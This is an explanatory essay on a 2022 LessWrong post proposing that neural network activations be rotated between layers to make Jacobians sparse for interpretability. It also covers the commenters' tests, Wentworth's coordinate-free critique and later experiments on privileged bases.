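# "Taking the parameters which seem to matter and rotating them until they don't": a 2022 method for interpreting neural networks

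## The problem the post addresses and the change it proposes

"Taking the parameters which seem to matter and rotating them until they don't" is a short post by Garrett Baker on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish early work. It proposes a way to make a trained neural network easier to interpret. The method uses a rotation to describe the numbers inside the network differently, so that each number affects only a few of the numbers that come after it, without changing what the network computes.

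Baker published the post on 26 August 2022, according to the forum's index of posts tagged *MATS Program*. MATS (then called SERI MATS) is a research and mentorship programme in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend. His résumé lists a placement there from June to September 2022 under John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The post therefore dates from late in the placement and reads like a progress report, with preliminary results from one small network.

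### Why a network is hard to read

The post is a work of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their answers. Two months earlier, Olah had compared this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). An engineer doing that has only the machine's instructions and must work out what they do. Baker later used much the same comparison.

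A simple network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new list, whose entries are called its activations. Baker's test network recognises handwritten digits. Its first list gives the brightness of each pixel, its last gives a score for each digit from 0 to 9, and the lists in between have no labels. To produce one entry of a new list, a layer multiplies every incoming number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each such entry is a neuron. Training sets the weights, which are the network's parameters.

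Olah compared a network's weights to a program's instructions and its activations to the program's memory. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so a reader who cannot interpret those two activations cannot interpret the weight. Engineers can understand ordinary software because its memory divides into variables that they can study one at a time. Olah concluded that activations must also somehow divide into parts that can be understood separately.

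Baker starts from the problem that neural networks are hard to divide into parts that can be studied separately. He calls them "non-local", meaning that a change to a small part of one layer's activations changes a large part of the next layer's. In a network where a layer of 100 neurons feeds another layer of 100, suppose neuron 17 affects only three neurons in the second layer. A researcher can examine those three, then whatever they affect in turn, and so trace out a circuit, a small part of the network that does an identifiable job. But if neuron 17 and all its neighbours each affect all 100, every neuron in the second layer depends on the entire first layer, and the researcher has no clear way to separate out a circuit.

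The Jacobian of a layer measures how strongly each input activation affects each output activation at one data point, such as a particular image of a 7. If an input activation changes by a tiny amount, each output activation changes by some multiple of that amount. This multiple is the slope, or derivative, of the output with respect to the input. The Jacobian is a table of these slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each input, so it has 10,000 entries for a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. A large entry means a strong effect, and a zero means no effect.

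The choice of data point matters because of the nonlinear function. If a neuron's sum is well below zero for this image, a small nudge leaves its output at zero, so its whole row of the table is zero. A different image may activate the same neuron.

A table is sparse when most of its entries are zero or very close to it. Baker measures how local a layer is by the average sparsity of the Jacobian over all the training inputs.

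### Inserting a rotation and its inverse

The same activations can be described in more than one way. On a map with a north-south grid, a well might be 3 km east and 1 km north of a village. Rotating the grid changes those numbers but not the well's location. The set of directions used for measuring is called a basis. The standard basis for activations has one direction per neuron, so measuring along it just means reading off each neuron's value.

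A rotation is a change of basis that preserves all lengths and angles and is exactly reversible. The software guide *Rotation Choices in RBIG* defines a rotation matrix as one whose inverse is its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged). In an example from Olah's note, a network's representation of a word might contain one direction for singular versus plural, another for male versus female and another for large versus small, none of them aligned with a single neuron. A suitable rotation gives each of these properties its own coordinate.

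Baker's central step goes as follows. Call the first layer f₁ and the second f₂, so that the first produces activations x = f₁(input) and the second produces y = f₂(x). Between them, insert a rotation R and then its inverse R⁻¹:

y = f₂(R⁻¹(R(f₁(input))))

Since R⁻¹ undoes R, y is the same as before for every input. We can treat R as part of the first layer, which then outputs the rotated activations z = Rx, and R⁻¹ as part of the second layer, which takes z and returns the same y. The network behaves the same way, but the activations between the layers are different, and the Jacobians on either side change from J₁ and J₂ to RJ₁ and J₂R⁻¹.

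A case with two neurons shows what there is to gain. Let the second layer compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₂ − x₁.

Every input affects every output, and the Jacobian has no zeros: its entries are 1, 1, −1 and 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

The layer computes y₁ = √2·z₁ and y₂ = √2·z₂ from these new activations. Each input now affects only one output, so half the entries in the table are zero. For x = (3, 1), both versions give y = (4, −2).

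Real layers also contain the nonlinear function, which limits where R can go because it acts on each neuron separately, so rotating before it and rotating after it give different results. Baker rotates the activations after the function has acted. R⁻¹ then comes directly before the next layer's weights, so one can multiply the two tables together once and keep the product as the new weights. R can't be merged into the first layer's weights in the same way, because the nonlinear function comes between them. It remains as one extra multiplication for each input, which takes little compute.

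A commenter asked whether any invertible matrix would work as well as a rotation, since the argument only needs the second step to undo the first. Answering a similar comment, Baker agreed that a wider class of transformations would work and said he might end up using it, as long as he normalised them. Without normalisation, a transformation could make every entry of J₂R⁻¹ as small as one likes by scaling up z, and the matrix would look sparse without being any easier to read. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve the sum of the squared entries, so they can concentrate the effects in fewer entries but can't shrink them all at once. In the two-neuron case, that sum is 4 both before the rotation (four entries of size 1) and after it (two entries of size √2).

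Baker also wanted to leave the training process alone, so the method applies to networks trained in the ordinary way. He thought this was important for anyone who hopes to form conjectures about agency and selection in general from what they find inside networks. Another commenter said the method would convincingly prove its value if it improved training. Baker replied that he didn't expect it to, because there was presumably a reason the network wasn't already in the interpretable basis.

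### Whether the tangle only moves into the rotation

One reader of the post asked whether the method merely moves the problem from the weights into R. The effects of z on y may be simple, but R is a new matrix between the old activations and the next layer, and it mixes all of those activations together.

This is true of R itself in the two-neuron case, where z₁ depends on both x₁ and x₂. Baker's answer was to treat the rotation as a change in how the program is written down. He compared it to translating assembly code, the barely readable notation closest to the machine's own instructions, into Python, a language designed for people to read. The translation process might be interesting, but someone who has the Python version and wants to know what the program does will read the Python.

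That answer works as long as nobody needs to go back to x and a readable version exists, which depends on the previous layer. Suppose the first layer takes two inputs a and b and computes x₁ = a − b and x₂ = a + b. Then the rotated activations are z₁ = √2·a and z₂ = √2·b, and the outputs are y₁ = 2a and y₂ = 2b, so the whole computation just doubles each input. All the mixing came from the coordinates between the two layers, and the rotation removes it from both layers.

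Suppose instead that the first layer passes its inputs on unchanged, so x₁ = a and x₂ = b. The same rotation still simplifies the second layer, but it complicates the first, which now computes z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (b − a)/√2. In this case the commenter's worry is correct. The mixing is part of what the network computes from a and b, so no choice of coordinates between the layers can remove it.

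Both outcomes are possible, and a researcher can't infer from the comparison with Python which one to expect in a trained network. Finding out requires looking at the Jacobians on both sides of the rotation, RJ₁ and J₂R⁻¹. According to a further, more pessimistic comment, networks that process images or text may be doing something that has no simple description, because "some programs are irreducible". The search for a rotation would still return its best candidate for such a network, but the result would be messy.

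### Wentworth's question and Baker's reason for trying

Nineteen days after Baker's post, his mentor Wentworth published *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* (2022), a more general treatment of the choice of coordinates. He observed that some researchers assign meaning to single neurons and others to directions in the space of activations, and he doubted that either group was right. He argued that the core problem of interpretability is that nobody knows "which internal structures we should assign meaning to". He wrote out the same change of coordinates as Baker, but for any reversible transformation, including those that give curved coordinates, and mentioned a fixed rotation in search of sparsity as one example. He also doubted how much sparsity can reveal when the choice of coordinates is completely free.

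Baker's project is one possible answer to Wentworth's question. It assigns meaning to whichever directions make the effects between layers sparse. In the post, he described the goal as finding "the basis our network is thinking in", which is a large claim for a sparsity score, but he was more modest in the comments. He wrote that he had tried the most obvious thing nobody else seemed to have done, and had not tried to derive a principled or meaningful basis. He expected it to be useful and perhaps the start of something fundamental, but not fundamental itself.

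The phrase "nobody else" was a slight overstatement. One commenter was doing "somewhat similar things" at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and another had already rotated the weights of two larger models using directions taken from their input tables. Statisticians have known about the underlying freedom to rotate for much longer. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* points out that swapping any two units in a middle layer doesn't change what the network computes. It connects the continuous version of this freedom to the "rotation problem" in factor analysis, a technique that explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones. Many rotated sets of hidden variables fit the data equally well, and analysts commonly choose a rotation that brings most of the connections close to zero. Baker was applying this familiar remedy to neural networks. Its use in statistics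 seems a decent reason to try it, but doesn't guarantee that it works on networks. His own test was whether the rotated description would help him understand what his digit network was doing.

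## How the rotations are found and what the first tests showed

The post describes what a good rotation should do but not how to find one. When a reader asked, Baker gave a procedure in the comments and warned that its details might change after he ran a few experiments.

### A score that rewards zeros

A computer can only search for the best rotation if it has a number to compare rotations by. For a table A with entries a, Baker used

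Sparsity(A) = −Σ 1/(|a| + 0.1),

where the sum runs over every entry. The name is a little confusing, because a lower value means more zeros. An entry of exactly zero contributes −10, an entry of 0.1 contributes −5, and an entry of 1 contributes about −0.91. The 0.1 keeps the fractions finite. Without it, a single zero would send the score to minus infinity, and a table with one zero would score as well as a table with fifty.

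Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the Jacobian

J = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

where each inner bracket is a row. All four entries have size 0.71, so each input affects both outputs equally. Now rotate the outputs by 45 degrees, using

R = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [−1, 1]].

The new table is RJ = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], in which each input affects one output. Here is how three possible scores change on the way there (each entry size occurs twice in the table):

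| Angle | Sizes of the entries | Baker's measure | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 and 0.71 | −4.96 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 22.5° | 0.92 and 0.38 | −6.10 | 2.61 | 2 |
| 40° | 1.00 and 0.09 | −12.51 | 2.17 | 2 |
| 45° | 1 and 0 | −21.82 | 2 | 2 |

Since rotations preserve the sum of squares, it is useless for this search. By that score every rotation is as good as every other.

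The sum of absolute values does fall, and it is a common choice here. A commenter asked why Baker hadn't used it or another score built from powers of the entries. Baker replied that he wanted zeros, that his own measure was better at producing them in practice, and that many of the others reward low numbers in general.

Two columns of four numbers, (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and roughly (0.98, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), show the difference. Both have a sum of squares of 1. The sum of absolute values is 1.4 for the first and 1.28 for the second, so that measure favours the second column, even though it has no zeros. Baker's measure gives −22.5 for the first and −15.9 for the second, and favours the first. The first column is probably more useful for tracing a circuit, since two of its four connections are absent. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which describes a later method, makes a similar distinction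 when it reports that its Jacobians became sparser "as opposed to merely becoming smaller".

One weakness of the measure is that the 0.1 sets a fixed scale. If every entry of J in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the same rotation would improve the score only from −37.4 to −38.2, because entries that small already count as near-zeros. Rescaling each table before the search would fix this. Baker's pictures of his results show normalised Jacobians, but he didn't say whether the search used them.

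### One layer after another

Baker wrote his digit network as

Model(input) = (M₃ ∘ NL ∘ M₂ ∘ NL ∘ M₁)(input),

which runs from right to left. The network multiplies the pixels by the weights M₁, applies the nonlinear function NL, multiplies by M₂, applies NL again, and multiplies by M₃ to get the ten digit scores.

A rotation between two layers changes the Jacobians on both sides of it, so the search needs somewhere to start. Baker started from the pixels, which he described as already being in a "preferred basis". A more usual term is a privileged basis, one that the network's architecture or training gives a reason to prefer. His reason was that the useful features of an image, at least the simplest ones, are local. To find a line in the bottom right corner, a network can ignore white pixels in the top left. He then worked forwards:

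1. Compute J₁, the Jacobian of NL ∘ M₁ at the input image. Choose R₁ to minimise Sparsity(R₁J₁).
2. Compute J₂, the Jacobian of NL ∘ M₂ ∘ R₁⁻¹ at the rotated activations from step 1. Choose R₂ to minimise Sparsity(R₂J₂).
3. Compute J₃, the Jacobian of M₃ ∘ R₂⁻¹ at the rotated activations from step 2. Choose R₃ to minimise Sparsity(R₃J₃).

The R₁⁻¹ in step 2 and the R₂⁻¹ in step 3 undo the previous rotation before the next weights act.

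In this order, Baker chooses each rotation to suit the layer before it. R₁ is chosen to make the first layer's table as sparse as possible, even if that makes the second layer's table worse. R₁ is fixed by step 2, so the search can recombine only the second layer's outputs, not its inputs.

Baker also mentioned the option of assuming that the output is in a preferred basis and starting there. This seems just as reasonable, since each output is the score for one digit. He didn't spell out the steps, but presumably one would choose R₂ to make M₃R₂⁻¹ sparse and then choose R₁ for the middle layer with R₂ already in place. The two orders may give different rotations. Comparing them would be an easy way to check whether the rotations reflect the network's structure or the order of the steps, but Baker didn't report doing this.

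The post's goal is average sparsity over all the training inputs, but Baker thought optimising this directly would take a lot of computation. The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If the first hidden layer had 100 neurons, J₁ would have 78,400 entries per image, or about 4.7 billion over the whole dataset, and the search would have to recompute them all after every small change to R₁. He hoped that a rotation found on one or a few images would also work on the rest. The last layer doesn't have this problem because no nonlinear function follows M₃, so J₃ is M₃R₂⁻¹ for every image.

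### Searching among rotations

Baker searched for the rotations using gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. The computer calculates how the score would change if each adjustable number changed slightly, moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. The learning rate, which sets the step size, was 0.0001.

Adjusting the entries of a rotation matrix one by one would soon produce something that isn't a rotation. Baker avoided this by adjusting a different table B, with no restrictions on its entries, and computing the rotation from it:

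R = exp(B − Bᵀ).

Here Bᵀ is the transpose of B. Their difference, A, is antisymmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns flips the sign of every entry. The exponential of A, exp(A), is the sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. This is the property that defined a rotation in the previous section, so exp(A) is a rotation whatever values gradient descent gives B.

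With two neurons, B = [[0, t], [0, 0]] gives a rotation by the angle t, and t = π/4 gives the matrix R from the worked example. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 such angles to adjust.

In the worked example, the slope of the score is exactly zero at t = 0, because a small turn in either direction improves the score equally. Gradient descent starting there would never move, but a slightly random starting point is enough to avoid this. It would then end at 45 degrees in one direction or the other, with the table [[1, 0], [0, −1]] or [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. These tables have the same score and differ only in the order and sign of the outputs.

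As one commenter pointed out, inserting a permutation and its inverse "would do nothing but shuffle the order". This leaves the measure unchanged, because a permutation only moves whole rows of the table and the measure sums over all the entries. Flipping the sign of an activation also leaves it unchanged, because the measure uses absolute values. The best rotation is therefore never unique, and anyone comparing two of them has to match up the order and the signs first.

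Allowing any invertible matrix instead of only rotations would create the opposite problem, because too many transformations would improve the score. For instance, dividing every entry of J by 1,000 changes the score in the worked example to −39.7, much better than the sparse table's −21.8. Baker rules this out by requiring the transformation to be normalised.

If the transformation could be any matrix, and J is square and has an inverse, one could choose J⁻¹ and get the identity matrix, with one effect per input, whatever the layer was doing. Rescaling the result would leave its zeros in place. A rotation can produce the identity, or a rescaled copy of it, only when the columns of J, drawn as arrows, are already at right angles and of equal length, as they are in the worked example. For J = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] the columns are 45 degrees apart, and since rotations preserve angles, no rotation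 can give each column a single non-zero entry in a different row. So the restriction to rotations matters, because it allows the search to fail.

Baker was not attached to gradient descent and asked readers for "a better way". One of them offered $100 for a method that would save him at least five hours of research time or that he liked enough to settle on. Most of the technical suggestions came from the commenter at Redwood Research:

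- The software library geotorch, which has since become part of the widely used PyTorch, can keep a matrix a rotation during the search.
- The QR decomposition splits any square matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection) called Q and a triangular matrix, so one could adjust an unrestricted matrix and keep only its Q. The commenter expected this to behave less well under gradient descent than Baker's exponential.
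- A semidefinite relaxation replaces a hard search with an easier one over a larger set of candidates, whose best value a computer can find reliably. That value puts a limit on how good any rotation could be. The commenter wasn't sure it would scale to problems of this size.

The same commenter called the search "just some random non-convex optimization problem" and doubted that there was much to gain over gradient descent, beyond a better starting point. In a non-convex problem, the score can have many separate low points, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. Baker said he would try Q as a starting point. A later method, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), avoids the search by computing its rotation directly from the Jacobians at all the data points.

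### The digit network

The post's evidence is two pictures of the middle layer's Jacobian, one before and one after "a rough version" of the method. For the second picture, Baker rotated the layer's outputs into the basis that made the Jacobian sparsest. In the comments he wrote that the middle layer "undergoes a drastic change", but that the method could hardly make the Jacobians at either end of the network any sparser. For the last layer, the search returned the identity matrix, which means no rotation. He called these results preliminary. His reply to a question about the pictures implies that they show a single data point, and he gave no scores, counts of near-zero entries or layer sizes.

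The shapes of the tables could explain much of why the middle one changed a lot and the ones at the ends changed little. The QR decomposition guarantees that some rotation of the outputs will turn any 100-by-100 table into a triangular one, with zeros in all 4,950 places below the diagonal. That is almost half the entries, even in a table of random numbers. If both hidden layers had 100 neurons, the same guarantee would cover only about 6% of the first layer's 78,400 entries and 45 of the last layer's 1,000, so one would expect roughly this pattern from any network of this shape. It may also matter that the pixels and digit scores at the two ends already have meanings, while the middle has none. To learn more, Baker would have needed to count the near-zero entries and run the same search on an untrained network, and he reported neither.

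The identity result is also hard to interpret. Baker took it as some evidence that the best basis for one layer's outputs is also the best for the next layer's inputs, but he didn't say on which side of the last layer he had applied the rotation. If it was on the digit scores, nearly two billion other rotations are as good as the identity, because they only reorder the ten scores and flip signs. A search that returns the identity most likely started close to it and stayed there. The original basis could have been the best one, or the search could have got stuck in the nearest low point. Getting stuck is a serious possibility because, under Baker's measure, moving an entry away from exact zero immediately makes the result much worse, even when a larger rotation would improve it. Repeating the search from several random starting points would help distinguish these explanations.

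One commenter thought the second picture showed most of the output depending on fewer than 20 neurons, and asked how this affected the network's performance. The rotation alone doesn't affect it, because the outputs stay the same for every image. Another reader hoped the rotation might make the network more robust, but an image that fools the original network will also fool the rotated one. Setting the small entries to zero could change the network's performance. That would be a good test, because a circuit that ignores those entries is a fair description of the network only if the network still works without them. Baker didn't report trying it.

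### A trial on two larger models

A LessWrong user called CRG commented that they had already rotated two larger models. These were CLIP, which matches images with captions, and GPT-J, a language model. Both are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. CRG took a single rotation from the embedding matrix, which turns the model's input into its first activations, and applied it to all the weights connected to the residual stream.

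The rotation came from a singular value decomposition rather than a search. This decomposition breaks any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches along separate directions, and another rotation. Baker explained in *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* that this is appealing because each output depends on only one input after the two changes of basis. The directions that the decomposition picks out are called singular vectors.

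CRG reported that the rotation "seemed to induce sparsity" in the weights near the first layer, but less so deeper in the model, and much less in GPT-J than in CLIP. Baker replied that he had found the opposite, since his first layer hardly changed. The two findings don't really conflict, because the methods differed. CRG chose one rotation for the whole model to suit the input table, so it is not surprising that the nearest layers benefited most. Baker chose a new rotation for each layer. CRG also looked at weights, while Baker looked at Jacobians, and neither gave figures.

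CRG looked at what the new directions stood for, which Baker hadn't yet done. Some were easy to interpret. The strongest was related to how often each token (a word or piece of a word) occurs. In GPT-J, one direction ran from religion to technology and another from positive to negative feeling. The top directions in CLIP picked out colours and the coarseness of visual patterns. The examples are encouraging, but CRG didn't report how many directions had no clear meaning. The examples also come from a decomposition that doesn't aim for zeros, so they are not evidence for Baker's sparsity score.

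### No published sequel

Baker planned to move on to a transformer or another more complicated network if the method gave some insight into the digit network. He doesn't seem to have published a report of either step. His résumé lists neither the post nor a sequel among his publications. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists one paper of his, *Structural Inference* (2026), which interprets small language models by a different method.

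His post on gradient updates used an MNIST network again, but it looked at how the weights changed during training. Over ten runs, an average of 92.5 directions out of about 2,000 possible accounted for most of the change. A commenter doubted that "purely unsupervised linear methods" would do much for interpretability. The commenter had worked on a small network whose algorithm was fully known, and the same decomposition there gave only five important directions, most of which were still hard to interpret. Baker's search for rotations is also such a method, because it looks for directions without any information about what they should mean.

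In later comments, Baker wrote that interpretability research overall "seems net-bad" because its results can also help people build more capable AI. He argued that building more capable AI is easier than alignment and has more people working on it. He recommended narrower work on the values of AI models. He didn't mention the rotation method there, so a connection between this change of mind and the missing sequel is only a guess.

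## What a sparse Jacobian does and does not show

Baker's second picture shows a much sparser Jacobian than his first, but a search over thousands of angles will nearly always find some improvement. Some of the sparsity may therefore come from the freedom to choose coordinates rather than from the network. For a single data point, we can use linear algebra to calculate fairly exactly how much comes from each.

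### The zeros that come free

In any square Jacobian J with n inputs and n outputs, each column is a vector that shows how the outputs change when one input increases. We can use these columns to build new output axes one at a time. The first axis points along the first column. The second is at right angles to the first, in the plane that contains the first two columns. The third is at right angles to both, in the space of the first three columns, and so on.

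The first column now lies entirely along the first axis, so its entries on all the other axes are zero. The second column has entries only on the first two axes, the third only on the first three. The new table is triangular, with n(n − 1)/2 zeros below the diagonal. This is the QR decomposition J = QT, where T is the new table, and the rotation that produces the zeros is R = Q⁻¹. For example,

J = [[3, 1], [4, 2]] and R = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]] give RJ = [[5, 2.2], [0, 0.4]].

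J was not sparse before the rotation. Starting from the second column instead gives a different rotation and puts the zero in the other column. With 100 inputs there are 100! possible orders, and in general each gives a different rotation with the same number of zeros, 4,950. Zeros of this kind therefore can't identify one basis as the network's own.

A rotation of n outputs has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable angles, and each angle can set one entry of the Jacobian to zero. In a table of random numbers, a rotation can produce no more zeros than this, with probability 1. If Baker's middle layer had 100 neurons on each side, exact zeros would start to count as evidence somewhere above 4,950. In practice the threshold is less clear, because a search can also produce many small but nonzero entries, and because neurons that are inactive for an image give whole rows of zeros before any rotation.

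Rotating the inputs as well removes almost everything. The table JᵀJ is symmetric, and for every symmetric table there is a full set of perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₙ that it only stretches:

JᵀJvᵢ = σᵢ²vᵢ.

Use these as the input axes. For two different directions,

(Jvᵢ)·(Jvⱼ) = vᵢ·(JᵀJvⱼ) = σⱼ²(vᵢ·vⱼ) = 0,

so J turns perpendicular input arrows into perpendicular output arrows. Take those as the output axes, and each input affects exactly one output, with strength σᵢ. This is the singular value decomposition, and the strengths are the singular values. In the example they are about 5.46 and 0.37. A layer of 100 by 100 ends up with 9,900 zeros out of 10,000, whatever the layer does.

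Baker's procedure isn't guaranteed to produce this diagonal table, because the previous step has already fixed the input axes. But once R₁ is in place, if the next layer's Jacobian is square, some R₂ will make it triangular.

### Two tests from the comments

One commenter asked Baker whether his Jacobian came from a single data point, and suggested looking for one rotation that makes the Jacobian sparse at many data points. The commenter thought such a rotation would be easier to interpret as dividing the network into a small number of information channels. Baker replied that he was already planning to try this.

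The counting argument shows why this is a stronger test. A 100-by-100 layer has a million Jacobian entries over 100 images, but the rotation still has only 4,950 angles. If the 100 Jacobians were unrelated, choosing those angles could make less than 0.5% of the entries exactly zero. A rotation that made most of the entries tiny, including on images not used to find it, would have to reflect something the Jacobians share.

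Some of what the Jacobians for different images share is trivial, though. A layer's Jacobians all come from the same weights, with each row multiplied by the slope of that neuron's nonlinear function at that image. The last layer's Jacobian is the same for every image, so any rotation passes the test there. The test is more informative in the middle of the network, where different images activate different neurons.

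The commenter also suggested taking a stretch of the network, X → Y → Z, and checking whether two separate searches find the same basis for Y. One search would look for the basis that makes X → Y sparsest, and the other for the basis that makes Y → Z sparsest.

Linear algebra doesn't guarantee that the two bases for Y match. It can make either table diagonal, but only by choosing axes for Y that suit that table, and the other table may need different axes. The earlier two-neuron layer, which a 45-degree turn makes diagonal, can produce either outcome. If the preceding layer computes a − b and a + b, a search on that preceding layer returns the same turn, and the bases match. If the preceding layer instead passes a and b through unchanged, its table is sparsest with no turn, so the bases differ. In a layer of 100 neurons, a real match would be easy to tell from chance, because the closest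 of 100 directions in an unrelated basis typically has a cosine of only about 0.27 with a given direction, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Baker liked the idea but was "slightly skeptical" that the rotations would agree, although he counted his identity result for the last layer as some evidence that they might. Another reader said the two bases should mostly match if the rotated basis means something, rather than just making the picture easier to understand. Baker answered that this was why he doubted there would be a positive result, since he had not tried to derive a principled basis. He seems to have published no result for either test, and his pictures don't show whether the rotated basis means anything.

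### Wentworth's argument from coordinate freedom

Wentworth's *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* takes the worry to its limit. He treats a network as a sequence of states xᵢ, with a function fᵢ that turns each state into the next. Any reversible function gᵢ can redescribe a state as x′ᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ). To keep the network's behaviour the same, the layers on either side change to

f′ᵢ₋₁ = gᵢ ∘ fᵢ₋₁ and f′ᵢ = fᵢ ∘ gᵢ⁻¹.

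Baker's rotation is the special case in which gᵢ is R. Wentworth requires an interpretability method to assign the same meaning to the same structure whichever gᵢ someone uses. He then asks what structure is left to find.

Near a single data point, a smooth change of coordinates multiplies the Jacobian by an invertible matrix on each side. This preserves the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the outputs can respond, but it can change everything else. The singular value decomposition makes the Jacobian diagonal, and rescaling the output axes by 1/σᵢ for each non-zero singular value σᵢ turns those values into ones. Any two layers whose Jacobians have the same size and rank can be reduced to the same matrix in this way, so no local measurement that is independent of coordinates can tell them apart.

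| Permitted change of coordinates | What any 100-by-100 Jacobian can become | What the change can't alter |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the outputs | Triangular, with at least 4,950 zeros | The columns' lengths and angles |
| Rotating outputs and inputs | Diagonal, with at least 9,900 zeros | The singular values |
| Any smooth reversible change | Diagonal, with only ones and zeros | The rank |

The Jacobian's rank can still be informative. In Wentworth's example, two layers have 512 activations each, but 22 numbers summarizing the first layer are enough to compute the second. The Jacobian then has rank at most 22 at every data point, which a researcher can detect by computing its singular values at many points.

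He next looked for structure that doesn't show up near a single point, using functions from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself. Suppose one function sends three of the values to one output and the other two to another, while a second function sends four values to one output and the last value to another. Both pass through a summary with two possible values, so the previous standard doesn't distinguish them. But no relabelling of inputs and outputs can turn one into the other, because relabelling doesn't change how many inputs share an output. The inputs that share an output form a level set, so the level set sizes are 3 and 2 for the first function, and 4 and 1 for the second. For functions between finite sets of given sizes, these sizes are the only structure that every relabelling preserves.

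Sizes mean little for continuous activations, since a smooth change of coordinates can stretch a short interval into an infinite line. The change preserves topology, for example whether the inputs that produce a given output form a line, a circle or a knot. Wentworth guessed that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability, and topology would add a little more.

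Sparsity is missing from this list. Some choice of coordinates always makes the layers sparse, so, in his words, "we gain no information by finding sparsity in a net". He still expected sparsity to play a big role in any working theory, and concluded that the theory must restrict which coordinates are allowed.

Wentworth's conclusion is too strong for Baker's method, because Baker allowed only rotations, which can't make every table equally sparse. A commenter made the related point to him that the matrix of inner products between the activations over a set of inputs has natural axes, which come out the same from any rotated starting point. Wentworth agreed that this works if rotations are the only permitted changes. But a uniquely defined basis needn't be sparse or meaningful, and Baker chose rotations largely for practical reasons.

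### Where a restriction could come from

Wentworth considered three sources. The first is the data. Images and text have structure, such as which pixels are next to each other, that an arbitrary change of coordinates would destroy. Baker relied on this structure when he started his search from the pixels. Wentworth had reservations about using it because it brings in the researcher's knowledge, when the aim is to use only what the network has learned.

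Baker found the distribution of the network's initial parameters more promising. A set of coordinates that makes every layer sparse may be very sensitive to the exact weights. If a small change to the weights barely affects the network's behaviour but completely changes the sparse coordinates, an interpretation built on them isn't robust. This can happen with the triangular construction. When two columns of the Jacobian are nearly parallel, the small difference between them sets the direction of the next axis, so a slight change in the weights can greatly change that direction. Baker could easily have checked for this by changing the weights slightly and repeating his search.

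The training process might also favour some coordinates. Wentworth thought the right response would be to study all of training in a coordinate-free way, and he guessed that this would mostly lead back to parameter sensitivity.

A commenter objected that the usual reason to expect a privileged basis is simpler and comes from the network's architecture. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces each neuron's value with zero if it is negative. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and it remains (0, 0) when the axes are turned back. So the network's operations distinguish the neuron axes from all others. Wentworth replied that ReLUs no longer suffice to single out a basis once curved coordinates are allowed.

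That answer protects his general argument, but the objection matters for Baker, who only allowed rotations. He rotated activations immediately after the nonlinear function, where the architecture gives a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look at single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) warns that even in a privileged basis, features often don't line up with the axes.

A commenter later pointed out that if the redescribed network must still be an ordinary ReLU network, its parameters can differ from the original's only by reordering and rescaling the neurons, except in special cases where a smaller network could compute the same function. The commenter suspected that training pushes real networks towards these special cases, since many of their weights can easily be deleted.

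### Experiments on privileged bases

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether a network can adapt to a randomly rotated basis. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. This shows that the neuron axes matter to a network with nonlinear functions. It doesn't count against Baker's method, which also inserts the inverse rotation and so does no damage.

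The neuron axes don't seem to be the only ones that work. The same researchers trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and matched their neurons as well as possible. The match hardly improved when the networks were made up to 32 times wider, and for all but the narrowest networks it was worse than the match between two untrained ones. In tests on other architectures, freezing the first two blocks of layers to be identical improved the match considerably. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) used a different baseline and is more favourable to neurons. It found that the axes of separately trained image networks matched better than they did after rotation. Both findings can hold, since a match can be better than chance and still poor.

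In a transformer, no nonlinear function acts on single coordinates of the residual stream, so in theory its axes should be arbitrary. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. Models trained with random rotations built into every read from and write to the residual stream performed just as well, so the special axes were apparently a side effect of training.

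They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for every parameter and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Caples and Neuhaus tested this explanation on a 12-million-parameter model in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. With Adam, kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With ordinary gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, it stayed at that value throughout. Adam may not be enough to produce large outliers, since *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports much smaller activations in models that still used Adam but had a changed architecture.

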